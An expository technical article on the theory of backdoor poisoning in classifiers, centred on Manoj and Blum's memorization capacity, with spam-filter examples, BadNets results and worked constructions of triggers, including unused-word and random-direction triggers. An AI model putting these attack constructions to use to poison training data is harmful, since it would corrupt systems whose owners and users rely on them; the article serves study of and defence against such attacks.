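# Excess capacity and backdoor poisoning: when training data can plant a backdoor, and when it can be found or removed

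## What a backdoor planted through training data is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". It learns its sorting rule from a training set of labeled examples. In a backdoor attack through training data, or backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds examples to this set that contain a trigger, which is a specific change to the input. The attacker gives these examples a wrong label, called the target label. If the attack succeeds, the trained classifier works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the target label to inputs with the trigger. Several research groups demonstrated these attacks on neural networks in 2017. Theorists have since studied when they can exist, how many poisoned examples they need, and when the person training the classifier can find the poison or undo its effect.

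*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains the attack with a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam, marks each email with something a reader would not notice, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, and gets these emails into the training set labeled "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail. The attacker can then put the same mark on new spam, and most of it will get through. Unmarked spam still goes to the spam folder, so the filter's owner has little reason to suspect anything.

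The usual way to check a filter is to run it on labelled emails held back from training and count the mistakes. This estimates the average error on the kind of mail the owner collects. If none of that mail carries the mark, the filter's behaviour on marked mail does not affect the average. A backdoored filter can therefore give the same results as a clean one on every test email but different results on every piece of marked spam. A larger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average. The error on the training set does not reveal the attack either, because the backdoored filter fits the poisoned emails as well as it fits the rest.

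Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* by poisoning a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different target digit. On clean images, the poisoned networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. On triggered images, they missed the target label at most 0.09% of the time. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. These networks are tiny by today's standards, but their size is not why testing on clean images missed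 the attack.

An attacker who wanted to ruin the filter altogether could, for example, flood the training set with randomly mislabelled mail. The filter would lose accuracy, and testing it on the same held-back emails would show the loss. Security researchers call this an attack on availability. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) classes backdoors as attacks on integrity, in which the system stays in service and fails where the attacker wants it to. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still uses this division in its taxonomy of attacks, which the OECD summarises as sorting attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. A backdoor attacker needs accuracy on clean inputs to stay high, since otherwise the owner would throw the classifier away. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack on this point with an earlier one by Shen and colleagues, in which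 poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed that network before anyone used it.

### Five terms from learning theory

To illustrate the standard terms in the theory of backdoors, suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links in an email. Emails arrive at random from a distribution $D$, which fixes how likely each possible email is.

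The *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses. Here it could be the rules "spam if the email has at least $k$ links" for each $k$. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) means choosing any classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set. For example, if the four-link rule gets two training emails wrong and every other rule gets more wrong, ERM picks the four-link rule. If several rules tie for the fewest errors, ERM may return any of them.

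Learning is *realizable* when the hypothesis class contains the true classifier, the rule that gives every input its correct label. In the example, this would hold if spam were exactly the mail with five or more links. In the realizable case, ERM can always reach zero training error on clean data, because the true classifier does.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures a class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The link-counting rules can label any single email spam or not spam, depending on $k$. But no rule labels an email with three links spam and one with seven not spam, so the VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers through the origin, which multiply each of $d$ features by a weight and take the sign of the sum, are a richer class with VC dimension $d$.

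*Uniform convergence* is the reason that ERM works. With enough training data, the error of every classifier in the class on the training set comes close to its error on new inputs, for all classifiers at once. After enough emails, the three-link rule, the four-link rule and all the others make about the same share of mistakes on the training mail as they will on tomorrow's mail, so the winner on the training set is a safe choice. How much is enough depends on the VC dimension. In the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors, about

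$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples suffice to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every classifier in the class $H$ with zero training error is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs.

This guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution $D$ as the training data, and a backdoor attacker uses inputs that $D$ never produces. The guarantee is also limited in practice because, as Manoj and Blum point out, arguments from VC dimension and uniform convergence do not account for how neural networks generalize. Theorems built on these arguments therefore do not automatically carry over to deep learning.

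### Manoj and Blum's setting

Manoj and Blum consider classification with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. The true classifier $h^*$ belongs to the hypothesis class $H$, and the learner uses ERM. Each label must have a probability of at least 1/50, because otherwise a classifier could fail completely on a rare class and still have a low average error. A later paper, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), notes that Manoj and Blum's result assumes two roughly balanced classes.

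"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" models a trigger as a *patch function*, which takes an input and returns a changed input. The patch may be visible, but it must not change the correct label. A patch is *fully consistent* with the true classifier $h^*$ if $h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$ for every possible input $x$. It meets a weaker condition, *consistent with probability 1*, if the equation holds for inputs drawn from the data distribution $D$, except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

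Linear classifiers show the difference between full consistency and consistency with probability 1. Let $h^*(x)$ be the sign of $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, the weighted sum of the features with weights $w^*$, and let the patch add a fixed vector $\eta$ to the input. If $\eta$ is perpendicular to $w^*$, the weighted sum does not change for any $x$, and the patch is fully consistent. Suppose instead that $\eta$ points in some other direction, but all the data lie at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary between the classes. If $\eta$ is shorter than $\gamma$, the patch cannot move any data point across the boundary, so it is consistent with probability 1. It may still move a point that is closer to the boundary than any of the data across it, and then it is not fully consistent. Manoj and Blum's results on when attacks exist require only consistency with probability 1.

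The attacker knows the distribution $D$, the true classifier $h^*$, and the trigger family, which is the set of patch functions the trigger must come from. The learner also knows the trigger family and can draw labelled examples from $D$, but knows neither $h^*$ nor which patch the attacker picked. In Manoj and Blum's slides, the learning problem is fixed first and the attacker learns $h^*$. Both sides then see the trigger family. Next, the attacker picks a patch and injects poisoned examples, and the learner runs ERM on the clean and poisoned examples together.

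Despite all this knowledge, the attacker can only draw $m$ random examples whose true label is not the target label, apply the patch, relabel them as the target and add them to the training data. The attacker cannot delete clean examples, choose unusual ones to poison or interfere with training. Gu and colleagues allowed much more. In their setting, the user hands the whole training job to an outside firm, and a malicious firm may change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand. In some of their digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings to get the training error to converge. Their results therefore show what a dishonest trainer can do, which poisoned data alone cannot always achieve when the trainer is honest.

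The attacker chooses a target label $t$, a patch from the family and the number $m$. The attack succeeds, in what Manoj and Blum call Problem 2, if three things hold:

1. Every poisoned example has the form $(\mathrm{patch}(x), t)$, and $t$ is the wrong label for it: $h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) \neq t$.
2. Some classifier in $H$ makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples taken together.
3. For every size of the clean set, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of that set, ERM on the combined data returns a classifier $\hat h$ such that

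$$\Pr_{x\sim D\,\mid\,h^*(x)\neq t}\big[\hat h(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = t\big]\;\geq\;1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The last requirement is that the attack success rate, the share of new inputs from the other class that receive the target label once they carry the trigger, is at least $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Because the model must also fit the training data perfectly, the poison does not show up as training error. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, a doctoral thesis (Manoj, 2025), restates the patch definition and these conditions without change.

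Low error on clean inputs, which is half of the definition of a backdoor, follows from the conditions when the clean set is large enough, although it is not one of them. ERM returns a classifier with zero error on the combined data, and therefore on the clean part, and uniform convergence then gives low error on new clean inputs. With only a handful of clean examples, the attack could meet every condition and the owner's filter could still be too inaccurate to use.

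The slides also give an example small enough to check by hand. Manoj and Blum use three bits, which are presented here as yes-or-no features of an email: whether it asks for money, whether it has an attachment, and whether it carries the hidden mark. Clean mail never has the mark, and the four combinations of the other two features are equally likely. An email is truly spam exactly when it asks for money. The hypothesis class consists of decision lists, which check rules in order and answer with the first one that applies. One list in the class is "if marked, not spam; otherwise, if it asks for money, spam; otherwise, not spam". This list classifies all clean mail correctly but labels all marked spam as not spam.

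ERM has to return a list like this once the poison includes a marked copy of both kinds of spam, with and without an attachment. Every decision list with zero training error then labels both kinds "not spam" when they carry the mark. Ten randomly drawn poisoned emails miss one of the two kinds with probability 1/512. The number of clean emails does not matter, because none of them carries the mark and so none conflicts with the poison. Ten poisoned emails work as well among a million clean ones, where they make up about 0.001% of the training set, as they do among a hundred.

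The definition requires the attack to succeed "for every size of the clean set", so the attacker has to fix $m$ and then succeed however much clean data the learner collects. Suppose the trigger also appears in ordinary mail, such as the line "Sent from my phone", and one spam email in a thousand ends with it. An attacker adds 100 such emails with the label "not spam". A learner with 10,000 clean spam emails has about ten that end with that line, so the poisoned emails outnumber them. A learner with a million has about a thousand. Any filter that treats phone-signed spam alike will then make fewer training errors by calling it spam, and the attack fails. Manoj and Blum's definition doesn't count this attack as a successful backdoor, although it could do real damage to a small firm's filter, because it works only when the poisoned emails outnumber the clean spam emails with the trigger.

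### Hard cases

Some changes to an input change its true label. If the attacker replaces the advertisement in a spam email with a genuine meeting invitation, the result is no longer spam, and a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. A few pen strokes can likewise turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Such patches are not consistent with the true classifier, so the definition excludes them. Other triggers change the true label only occasionally, such as a sticker that sometimes hides the word on a stop sign. Manoj and Blum call a patch $1-\beta$ consistent if it preserves the label with probability $1-\beta$, but they set $\beta$ to zero for the rest of the paper, so their theorems don't directly cover these triggers.

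Adversarial examples are small input changes, worked out after training, that make an honestly trained network err. An attacker who uses one needs no poison, so it would be odd to call the error a backdoor. Gu and colleagues include this distinction in their definition by requiring the backdoored model to give a different answer from an honestly trained one on triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum's conditions don't include this comparison.

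Whether the omission matters depends on how one reads ERM. If the attack must work against every classifier that ERM might return, then poison is necessary. The true classifier makes no errors on clean data, so ERM might return it when there is no poison, and a consistent patch causes it to err with probability zero. But a real learning program breaks ties in a fixed way, and the classifier it returns from clean data may already misclassify patched inputs. The attack would then meet the conditions even though the poison contributed nothing.

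Experiments can separate the effect of the poison from that of the trigger by first measuring what the trigger does to a clean model. Gu and colleagues did this for an attack meant to make a network identify a sign marked with a yellow square as any incorrect sign. The square alone lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned network classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the failure.

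Liu and colleagues sharply distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples. A backdoor requires a corrupted training process, which gives the attacker far more freedom in choosing the trigger's form. They did not expect defences against adversarial examples to work against backdoors, since a backdoored network has in a sense learned correctly from its data. Manoj and Blum showed that the two are less distinct by proving that, under certain assumptions, one such defence, minimizing the robust loss, can expose the poison. The robust loss is the share of examples that some trigger in the family can make the classifier get wrong.

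The definition excludes correctly labelled poison. In this kind of attack, the attacker adds examples that carry the trigger and have their proper label, hoping the model will still link the trigger to that label. In the spam case, these might be legitimate newsletters with the hidden mark, labelled "not spam". Manoj and Blum treat this as a separate line of research and note that it favours the attacker, because a person who inspects both the examples and their labels finds nothing wrong.

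The requirement that every poisoned label be false matters because, if all labels are correct, the true classifier fits the whole training set perfectly, including the poison. ERM might then return the true classifier, and the attack would fail. Correctly labelled poison can succeed only if the learner picks a different classifier that also fits perfectly, and error counts alone cannot determine which one it picks. A theorem about mislabelled poison therefore does not guarantee protection against correctly labelled poison.

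### Where the idea of spare capacity came from

In 2017 Gu and colleagues described a backdoored network as two networks in one: the first classifies the input, the second detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first when the trigger is present. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit both tasks into a network designed only for classification. In their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. A year later Liu and colleagues concluded that a network vulnerable to such an attack must have "spare learning capacity", and they tried to remove it by deleting neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs. This cut the success rate of an attack on face recognition from 99% to 0%, and of an attack on traffic signs from 98% to 35%. They then built an attack that used the same neurons for normal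 and triggered behaviour, and deletion no longer worked, so spare capacity could not mean only idle neurons. Manoj and Blum instead defined it as a property of the hypothesis class, which they called memorization capacity. It is the number of disjoint sets of inputs that the class can label freely while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1.

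## Memorization capacity and how to calculate it

Manoj and Blum define the capacity for a hypothesis class $H$ on a set of possible inputs, a clean distribution $D$, a true classifier $h^*$ and a family $\mathcal{C}$ of sets of inputs, which fixes the sets that count. The class can *memorize $k$ irrelevant sets* from $\mathcal{C}$ on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ nonempty sets $X_1,\dots,X_k$ in $\mathcal{C}$, no two of which overlap, such that for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k\in\{+1,-1\}$ some classifier $\hat h$ in $H$ satisfies two conditions:

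1. $\hat h(x)=b_i$ for every $x$ in $X_i$ and every $i$.
2. $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$.

The *memorization capacity*, written $\mathrm{mcap}(h^*,H,\mathcal{C})$, is the largest such $k$.

The definition fixes the sets first, then the labels, and then the classifier. The same sets must therefore work for all $2^k$ labellings, but each labelling may use a different classifier. With three sets, the class must contain at least eight classifiers that classify clean data equally well but each label the three sets in a different way.

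All inputs in a set get the same label. If the class can relabel half of the marked emails only by leaving the other half unchanged, it has not memorized the set. The sets must be nonempty because an empty set contains no input that could get the wrong label, so it would add to the capacity without the class memorizing anything. The sets cannot overlap because their labels are chosen freely, and an input in both $X_1$ and $X_2$ would need two different labels whenever $b_1\neq b_2$.

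The definition implies that clean data falls in each of the sets with probability zero, which is why Manoj and Blum call them irrelevant. Some classifier labels $X_1$ as $+1$ and another labels it $-1$. Both agree with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1, so they also agree with each other with probability 1. Since they disagree on every input in $X_1$, clean data must fall there with probability zero. This is also why condition 2 requires agreement only with probability 1. If it required agreement on every possible input, only $h^*$ would satisfy it, and the capacity would always be zero.

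In the link-counting example, the capacity depends on the true classifier even when the class and the mail stay the same. Suppose clean mail includes emails with every number of links except four. If the true rule is that emails with five or more links are spam, the rule "four or more" also classifies all clean mail correctly. The two rules differ only on emails with four links, so the class can give that set either label, and the capacity is 1. If the true rule is "two or more", every other rule in the class misclassifies some clean mail, and the capacity is 0. Manoj and Blum also define a capacity for the whole class, $\mathrm{mcap}(H)$, as the largest value over all possible true classifiers and all measurable sets, which is 1 in this example.

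The family $\mathcal{C}$ can be chosen to reflect which triggers the attacker has available. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains all measurable sets, the capacity can count sets that no available trigger produces. For a given target label, Manoj and Blum therefore restrict $\mathcal{C}$ to the sets that result from applying one available trigger to all clean inputs of the other class. They prove that an attack in their setting exists exactly when this restricted capacity is at least 1.

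In the link example with the five-link rule, an attacker could add links to short legitimate emails until they have four, and get them blocked as spam. The attacker can't use the same gap to get spam through, because an email with four links is legitimate under the true rule. Cutting a spam email down to four links changes its true label, so the patch is not consistent. The restricted capacity is therefore 1 for the target "spam" and 0 for the target "not spam".

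### Between zero and the VC dimension

For every class and distribution,

$$0\;\leq\;\mathrm{mcap}(H)\;\leq\;\mathrm{VC}(H).$$

The lower bound holds because the capacity is a count, which cannot be negative. For the upper bound, suppose the class can memorize $k$ sets, and pick one input from each. The $k$ inputs are distinct because the sets do not overlap. For every choice of labels, some classifier in the class gives each set its chosen label, so the input picked from that set gets the same label. The class can therefore label the $k$ inputs in every possible way, which means its VC dimension is at least $k$.

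The memorization capacity can be zero even when the class contains every possible classifier. Suppose an email has $n$ yes-or-no features and all $2^n$ combinations occur with positive probability. The class of all classifiers has VC dimension $2^n$, but there is nothing to memorize because every nonempty set of emails has positive probability.

Manoj and Blum show that the upper bound can be reached. In their example, all clean data sit at the origin of a $d$-dimensional space and have the label $+1$, and a linear classifier assigns $+1$ when its weighted sum is zero or more. Every linear classifier through the origin therefore labels the clean data correctly, whatever its weights. For any choice of labels $b_i \in \{+1, -1\}$, setting the $i$-th weight to $b_i$ gives the $i$-th unit vector the label $b_i$. The capacity is $d$, the same as the VC dimension. The clean data in this example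 all belong to one class. The assumption of balanced classes rules this out for backdoor attacks, but the bound does not need that assumption.

### A case with three features

Let the clean inputs be $(1,0,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0,0)$ with label $-1$, each with probability 1/2. The true classifier is the sign of the first feature. One of the attacker's two triggers adds 1 to the second feature, and the other adds 1 to the third. Neither changes the first feature, so both are fully consistent.

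Let $X_1$ contain the two clean inputs with the first trigger, $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. Let $X_2$ contain them with the second trigger, $(1,0,1)$ and $(-1,0,1)$. For any labels $b_1$ and $b_2$, consider the linear classifier

$$\hat h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x_1+2b_1x_2+2b_2x_3).$$

On clean inputs the last two terms are zero, so it agrees with the true classifier. On triggered inputs, the sum inside the sign function takes these values:

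| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(-1,1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | $(-1,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $3$ | $1$ | $3$ | $1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $3$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | $3$ | $1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | $-1$ | $-3$ |

In every row, both inputs in $X_1$ have the sign of $b_1$ and both inputs in $X_2$ have the sign of $b_2$, so the capacity is at least 2. The factor of 2 makes the trigger outweigh the first feature, which contributes at most 1 in either direction.

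The class cannot freely label a third set made up of the clean inputs with both triggers at once, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$. If a linear classifier gets the clean inputs right and assigns $+1$ to everything in $X_1$ and $X_2$, its second and third weights must each be at least as large as its first, so it must also assign $+1$ to inputs with both triggers.

No other choice of three sets works either. If linear classifiers in three dimensions can give three points any labels, the points are linearly independent, so $(1,0,0)$ is a weighted sum of them. A classifier's first weight is then the same weighted sum of its scores on the three points. Some labeling makes every term of that sum zero or negative, so any classifier that fits it has a first weight that is zero or negative and gets at least one clean input wrong. The capacity is therefore exactly 2, one less than the VC dimension.

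### Linear classifiers with unused dimensions

The same construction works for any linear classifier whose data leave some dimensions unused. Suppose the inputs have $d$ features but all clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace, with $s<d$. Each clean point has length at most $R$ and lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the true boundary. There are $d-s$ unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{d-s}$ that are perpendicular to the subspace and to one another. Let the $i$-th trigger move an input a distance $\eta_i$ along $v_i$.

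Manoj and Blum scale the true weights $w^*$ so that the weighted sum of every clean input has a size between 1 and $R/\gamma$. For labels $b_1,\dots,b_{d-s}$, they use the classifier

$$\hat h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big\langle w^*+\frac{2R}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{d-s} b_i\,\frac{v_i}{\eta_i},\;x\Big\rangle .$$

A clean input has no component along any $v_i$, so the added weights contribute nothing and the answer stays correct. For an input with the $j$-th trigger, the added weights contribute $2b_jR/\gamma$. The original sum has absolute value at most $R/\gamma$, which is too small to cancel this, so the label is $b_j$. All $2^{d-s}$ labellings are therefore possible, so the capacity is at least $d-s$. The three-feature case has $R=\gamma=1$, $d=3$ and $s=1$.

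The calculation assumes that $w^*$ lies in the subspace of the data. Any component of $w^*$ outside this subspace does not affect clean inputs, but it might cause a long trigger to cross the true boundary. The attacker can avoid this by using a shorter trigger.

One example is a spam filter that gives a weight to each of 50,000 words. Suppose clean mail uses only 20,000 of the words, and the true classifier depends only on those. The data then span at most 20,000 dimensions, and the capacity is at least 30,000. Each unused word can serve as a trigger, because clean mail doesn't constrain its weight and poisoned emails can set it.

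Manoj and Blum prove that the argument also works when the features are not raw inputs, for classifiers that take the sign of any weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, such as products of features. Some of these functions must be zero on all the clean data. The trigger must make one of them nonzero, always with the same sign, without changing the functions that the clean data uses. The sign must stay the same because a single weight has to push all triggered inputs towards the target label. Word counts always meet this sign condition because they are never negative.

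### A trigger chosen at random

In the attack above, the attacker knows which directions the data leave unused. Manoj and Blum show that this knowledge is unnecessary when the number of features is large enough. The attacker picks a random direction and adds a step of length 1 along it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives a successful trigger if the data have margin $\gamma$ and

$$d\;\geq\;C\,\frac{s\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

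for some constant $C$. The attacker still needs examples to mark and relabel, but does not need to know where the data lie.

The proof uses the fact that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed low-dimensional subspace. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, each square averages $1/d$ by symmetry. The same is true of the square of its component along any fixed direction, so that component has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt d$.

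The subspace has $s$ perpendicular directions. A standard concentration inequality bounds the chance that the trigger's component along one of them exceeds $\gamma/\sqrt s$ by $2e^{-c\,d\gamma^2/s}$, where $c$ is a constant. Adding up these chances over all $s$ directions gives at most $2s\,e^{-c\,d\gamma^2/s}$, which is below $\delta/2$ once $d$ meets the condition above. When no component exceeds $\gamma/\sqrt s$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the part of the trigger inside the subspace a length of at most

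$$\sqrt{s\cdot\frac{\gamma^2}{s}}=\gamma .$$

The part of the trigger that lies in the span of the data is too short to move clean data across the true boundary, so adding the trigger doesn't change the true label. The rest of the trigger is perpendicular to the data, and a linear classifier can give it enough weight to outweigh everything else in the input.

Manoj later improved the condition to $d$ of order $(s+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. The original proof bounds each of the $s$ components separately, which multiplies $s$ by a factor of $\log(s/\delta)$. The newer proof directly bounds the length of the part inside the subspace. This length averages at most about $\sqrt{s/d}$, and moving the random vector changes it by no more than the distance moved. Functions with this property stay close to their average on a high-dimensional sphere, here within about $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$. For $s=100$,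 $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the number of features needed drops from about 92,000 to about 10,500.

The condition on $d$ matters only for triggers longer than the margin. A trigger shorter than $\gamma$ cannot move clean data across the boundary, whatever its direction, and a random trigger almost surely has a component outside the subspace whenever $d>s$. If that component is tiny, the classifier needs a very large weight to detect it. ERM over all linear classifiers allows such weights, but a learner that limits their size might not.

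An attacker can also use a random direction against a learner who does penalize large weights. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, the attacker relies on the random direction being nearly perpendicular to each training example, and the clean data need not lie in a subspace. If the clean data have no component along the chosen direction, the poisoned and clean linear models make the same predictions on all clean inputs.

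### Linear classifiers with no room

The capacity can be positive even when the data span every dimension. Suppose inputs have two features, and the clean data are $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ with label $+1$, and $(-1,0.1)$ and $(-1,-0.1)$ with label $-1$. The true classifier is the sign of the first feature. These points span the whole plane, so $d-s=0$. Suppose a trigger adds 5 to the second feature. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1+b\,x_2)$ classifies all four clean points correctly whether $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and it gives every triggered point the label $b$. The capacity is therefore at least 1, because the gap between the classes leaves room for the boundary to tilt, and the trigger moves inputs far outside the range of the data.

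In Manoj and Blum's second example, the possible inputs form a closed, bounded, convex region with volume in all $d$ dimensions, excluding inputs exactly on the true boundary. Every ball inside the region has positive probability, so there is no gap, and a set has probability zero only if its volume is zero. A trigger has to return a possible input, so it cannot move an input out of the region. Under these conditions, the capacity for linear classifiers through the origin is 0.

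To see why, suppose another linear classifier has a different boundary. Both labels occur, so the true boundary passes through the interior of the region, and some interior point lies on it but not on the other boundary. In a small enough ball around that point, the second classifier gives only one label, while the true classifier gives $+1$ on one half and $-1$ on the other. The two disagree on half of the ball, which has positive probability. A linear classifier that agrees with the true one on clean data must therefore have the same boundary and the same labels everywhere.

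Manoj and Blum's proof of this is longer. They first show that any memorized input would have to lie on the surface of the region, because a linear classifier that is right on almost all inputs of one class is right on every interior point of that class. They then draw a line from such an input to an interior point of the other class and derive a contradiction, because a linear classifier changes its label at most once along a line.

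The result depends on the class as much as on the data. A richer class could give a single point in the same region a different label while keeping the probability of error on clean data at zero.

### Functions with a limited number of sign changes

Manoj and Blum's third example has such a class. Inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the data cover the whole domain. A classifier assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each number, and the hypothesis class contains every classifier that changes sign at most $d$ times from left to right. The true classifier changes sign $s$ times.

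Suppose the true classifier assigns $-1$ to numbers below 0.5 and $+1$ to the rest, so $s=1$, and the class allows $d=5$ changes. A classifier can assign $+1$ to the single number 0.2 if it changes sign just there and changes back immediately after. This uses two extra changes. It can do the same at 0.7 with two more, for a total of five. A single number has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so these exceptions do not affect the error on clean data. The class can make either exception, both or neither, and the capacity is at least 2. In general it is at least

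$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-s}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The formula gives only a lower bound. In the example, the number 0.5 can take either label, because it can join the interval on either side without adding another sign change. So the capacity is positive even when $d=s=1$ and the formula gives 0. Manoj and Blum exclude inputs on the true boundary from their convex region, so this does not happen in that example.

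To exploit the exception at 0.7, a trigger would have to turn every clean input labeled $+1$ into the number 0.7. The definition of a patch function allows this, but most practical triggers change only part of the input instead of replacing all of it.

The example also shows that the capacity depends on some sets having a probability of exactly zero. A computer that stores sixteen decimal places can represent only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, each with a probability of about $10^{-16}$. No nonempty set is then irrelevant, so the capacity is 0, although no learner would ever collect enough data to detect the difference.

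Linear classifiers have the same problem. With faint Gaussian noise added to every feature, the data no longer lie in a subspace, and any change to the direction of the boundary causes some errors on clean data. The capacity drops from at least $d-s$ to 0, even if those errors are too rare to appear in a training set. A capacity of zero therefore rules out attacks that work no matter how much clean data the learner has, but a learner with a limited training set may still be vulnerable.

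Memorization capacity also does not show how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can add only a few examples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, point out that results like Manoj and Blum's do not give the trade-off between the share of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger.

### Other measures of flexibility and memorization

Unlike memorization capacity, which is defined for a fixed clean task, the VC dimension does not depend on the clean task. A large VC dimension therefore does not imply that a backdoor is possible, as the class of all classifiers on $n$ yes-or-no features shows.

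Experiments with random labels also measure flexibility, but they replace the clean task instead of holding it fixed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the true labels of images with random ones and trained standard neural networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, even with the training settings unchanged. They also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were random, in a set of images with ten categories. As the random share approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this experiment that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, and yet generalize well on natural data.

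A network that fits random labels is very flexible, but the experiment does not test whether it can use that flexibility while still classifying clean images correctly. A class of classifiers can have either ability without the other. The class of all classifiers on $n$ yes-or-no features fits any labels on any set of distinct inputs, but its memorization capacity is 0 when every input has positive probability. The linear classifiers in the three-feature case cannot fit arbitrary labels on even four points, yet their capacity is 2.

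Memorizing rare training examples is part of the clean task. Manoj and Blum cite experiments by Feldman and Zhang on the theory that real data contain many unusual examples, which a model must memorize to do well on new data. Suppose one legitimate email in 100,000 is a legal notice that looks like spam. A filter may have to memorize such notices one by one, but they have positive probability, so a filter that gets them wrong no longer agrees with the true classifier with probability 1. They therefore do not count toward the capacity as irrelevant sets. If anything, they reduce it, because every classifier the definition allows must get them right, which leaves fewer classifiers with which to label other inputs freely.

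## Does spare capacity decide whether an attack exists?

Manoj and Blum claim that an attack exists exactly when the capacity restricted to the attacker's triggers is at least 1. This claim combines two theorems. The proof that this much capacity is enough for an attack is short and correct. The proof that it is necessary has a gap, and some hypothesis classes with zero capacity can be attacked. An extra assumption about the hypothesis class closes the gap.

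### Why positive capacity is enough

Fix a target label $t$ and suppose the capacity is at least 1. Then, for some trigger, the hypothesis class can memorize the *triggered set*, which is everything the trigger produces from clean inputs with the other label. The attacker uses this trigger, and the proof shows that the attack meets each of the three conditions for success.

1. *Every poisoned label is wrong.* The attacker starts from inputs whose true label is not $t$, and the trigger leaves true labels unchanged with probability 1.
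2. *Some classifier makes no training errors.* Since the class can memorize the triggered set, it contains a classifier that gives the whole set the label $t$ and agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1. This classifier fits the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. *New triggered inputs get the target label.* ERM may return a different classifier from the one in step 2, but that classifier must also fit all $m$ poisoned examples. These are independent draws from the triggered inputs, so uniform convergence applies to them on their own.

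Up to constants and logarithmic factors, step 3 needs

$$m\;\geq\;\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}$$

poisoned examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ that fits them then gives the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ of new triggered inputs. This covers whatever ERM returns, however many clean examples there are, as the definition requires.

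In the link-counting example, spam has five or more links and clean mail never has exactly four. One poisoned email with four links and the label "spam" is enough to plant a backdoor, because every rule that fits it classifies all four-link mail as spam.

The proof requires a finite VC dimension as well as memorization capacity. Suppose the hypothesis class contains every possible classifier, and emails have a feature so finely graded that no two emails are identical. This class has plenty of memorization capacity, but it also contains a classifier that gives the target label to only the $m$ poisoned emails and the correct label to all others, marked or not. That classifier also makes no training errors, so ERM may return it, and the attack then fails. This is consistent with the theorem, because an infinite VC dimension makes the required $m$ infinite. Here, the outcome depends on which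 of the many classifiers with no training errors the learner picks.

### Several attacks at once

A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ triggers at once. Manoj and Blum prove this by applying the same argument to $k$ batches of poisoned examples, one for each trigger. The class can give the $k$ memorized sets any combination of labels, so a single classifier fits the clean data and every batch. Uniform convergence must hold for the clean examples and for each batch, and the proof allows each of these $k+1$ parts to fail with probability $\delta/(k+1)$, so $\log(1/\delta)$ in the bound for each batch becomes $\log(k/\delta)$. In the linear spam filter with 30,000 unused words, an attacker could use one word to get spam through and another to get a competitor's newsletters blocked.

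The theorem allows the attacker to choose the $k$ target labels freely. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem counts memorized sets from both classes together. In the link example this count is 1, but the attacker can only get legitimate mail blocked, not get spam through. The theorem is correct if each memorized set comes from inputs whose true label differs from that trigger's target label.

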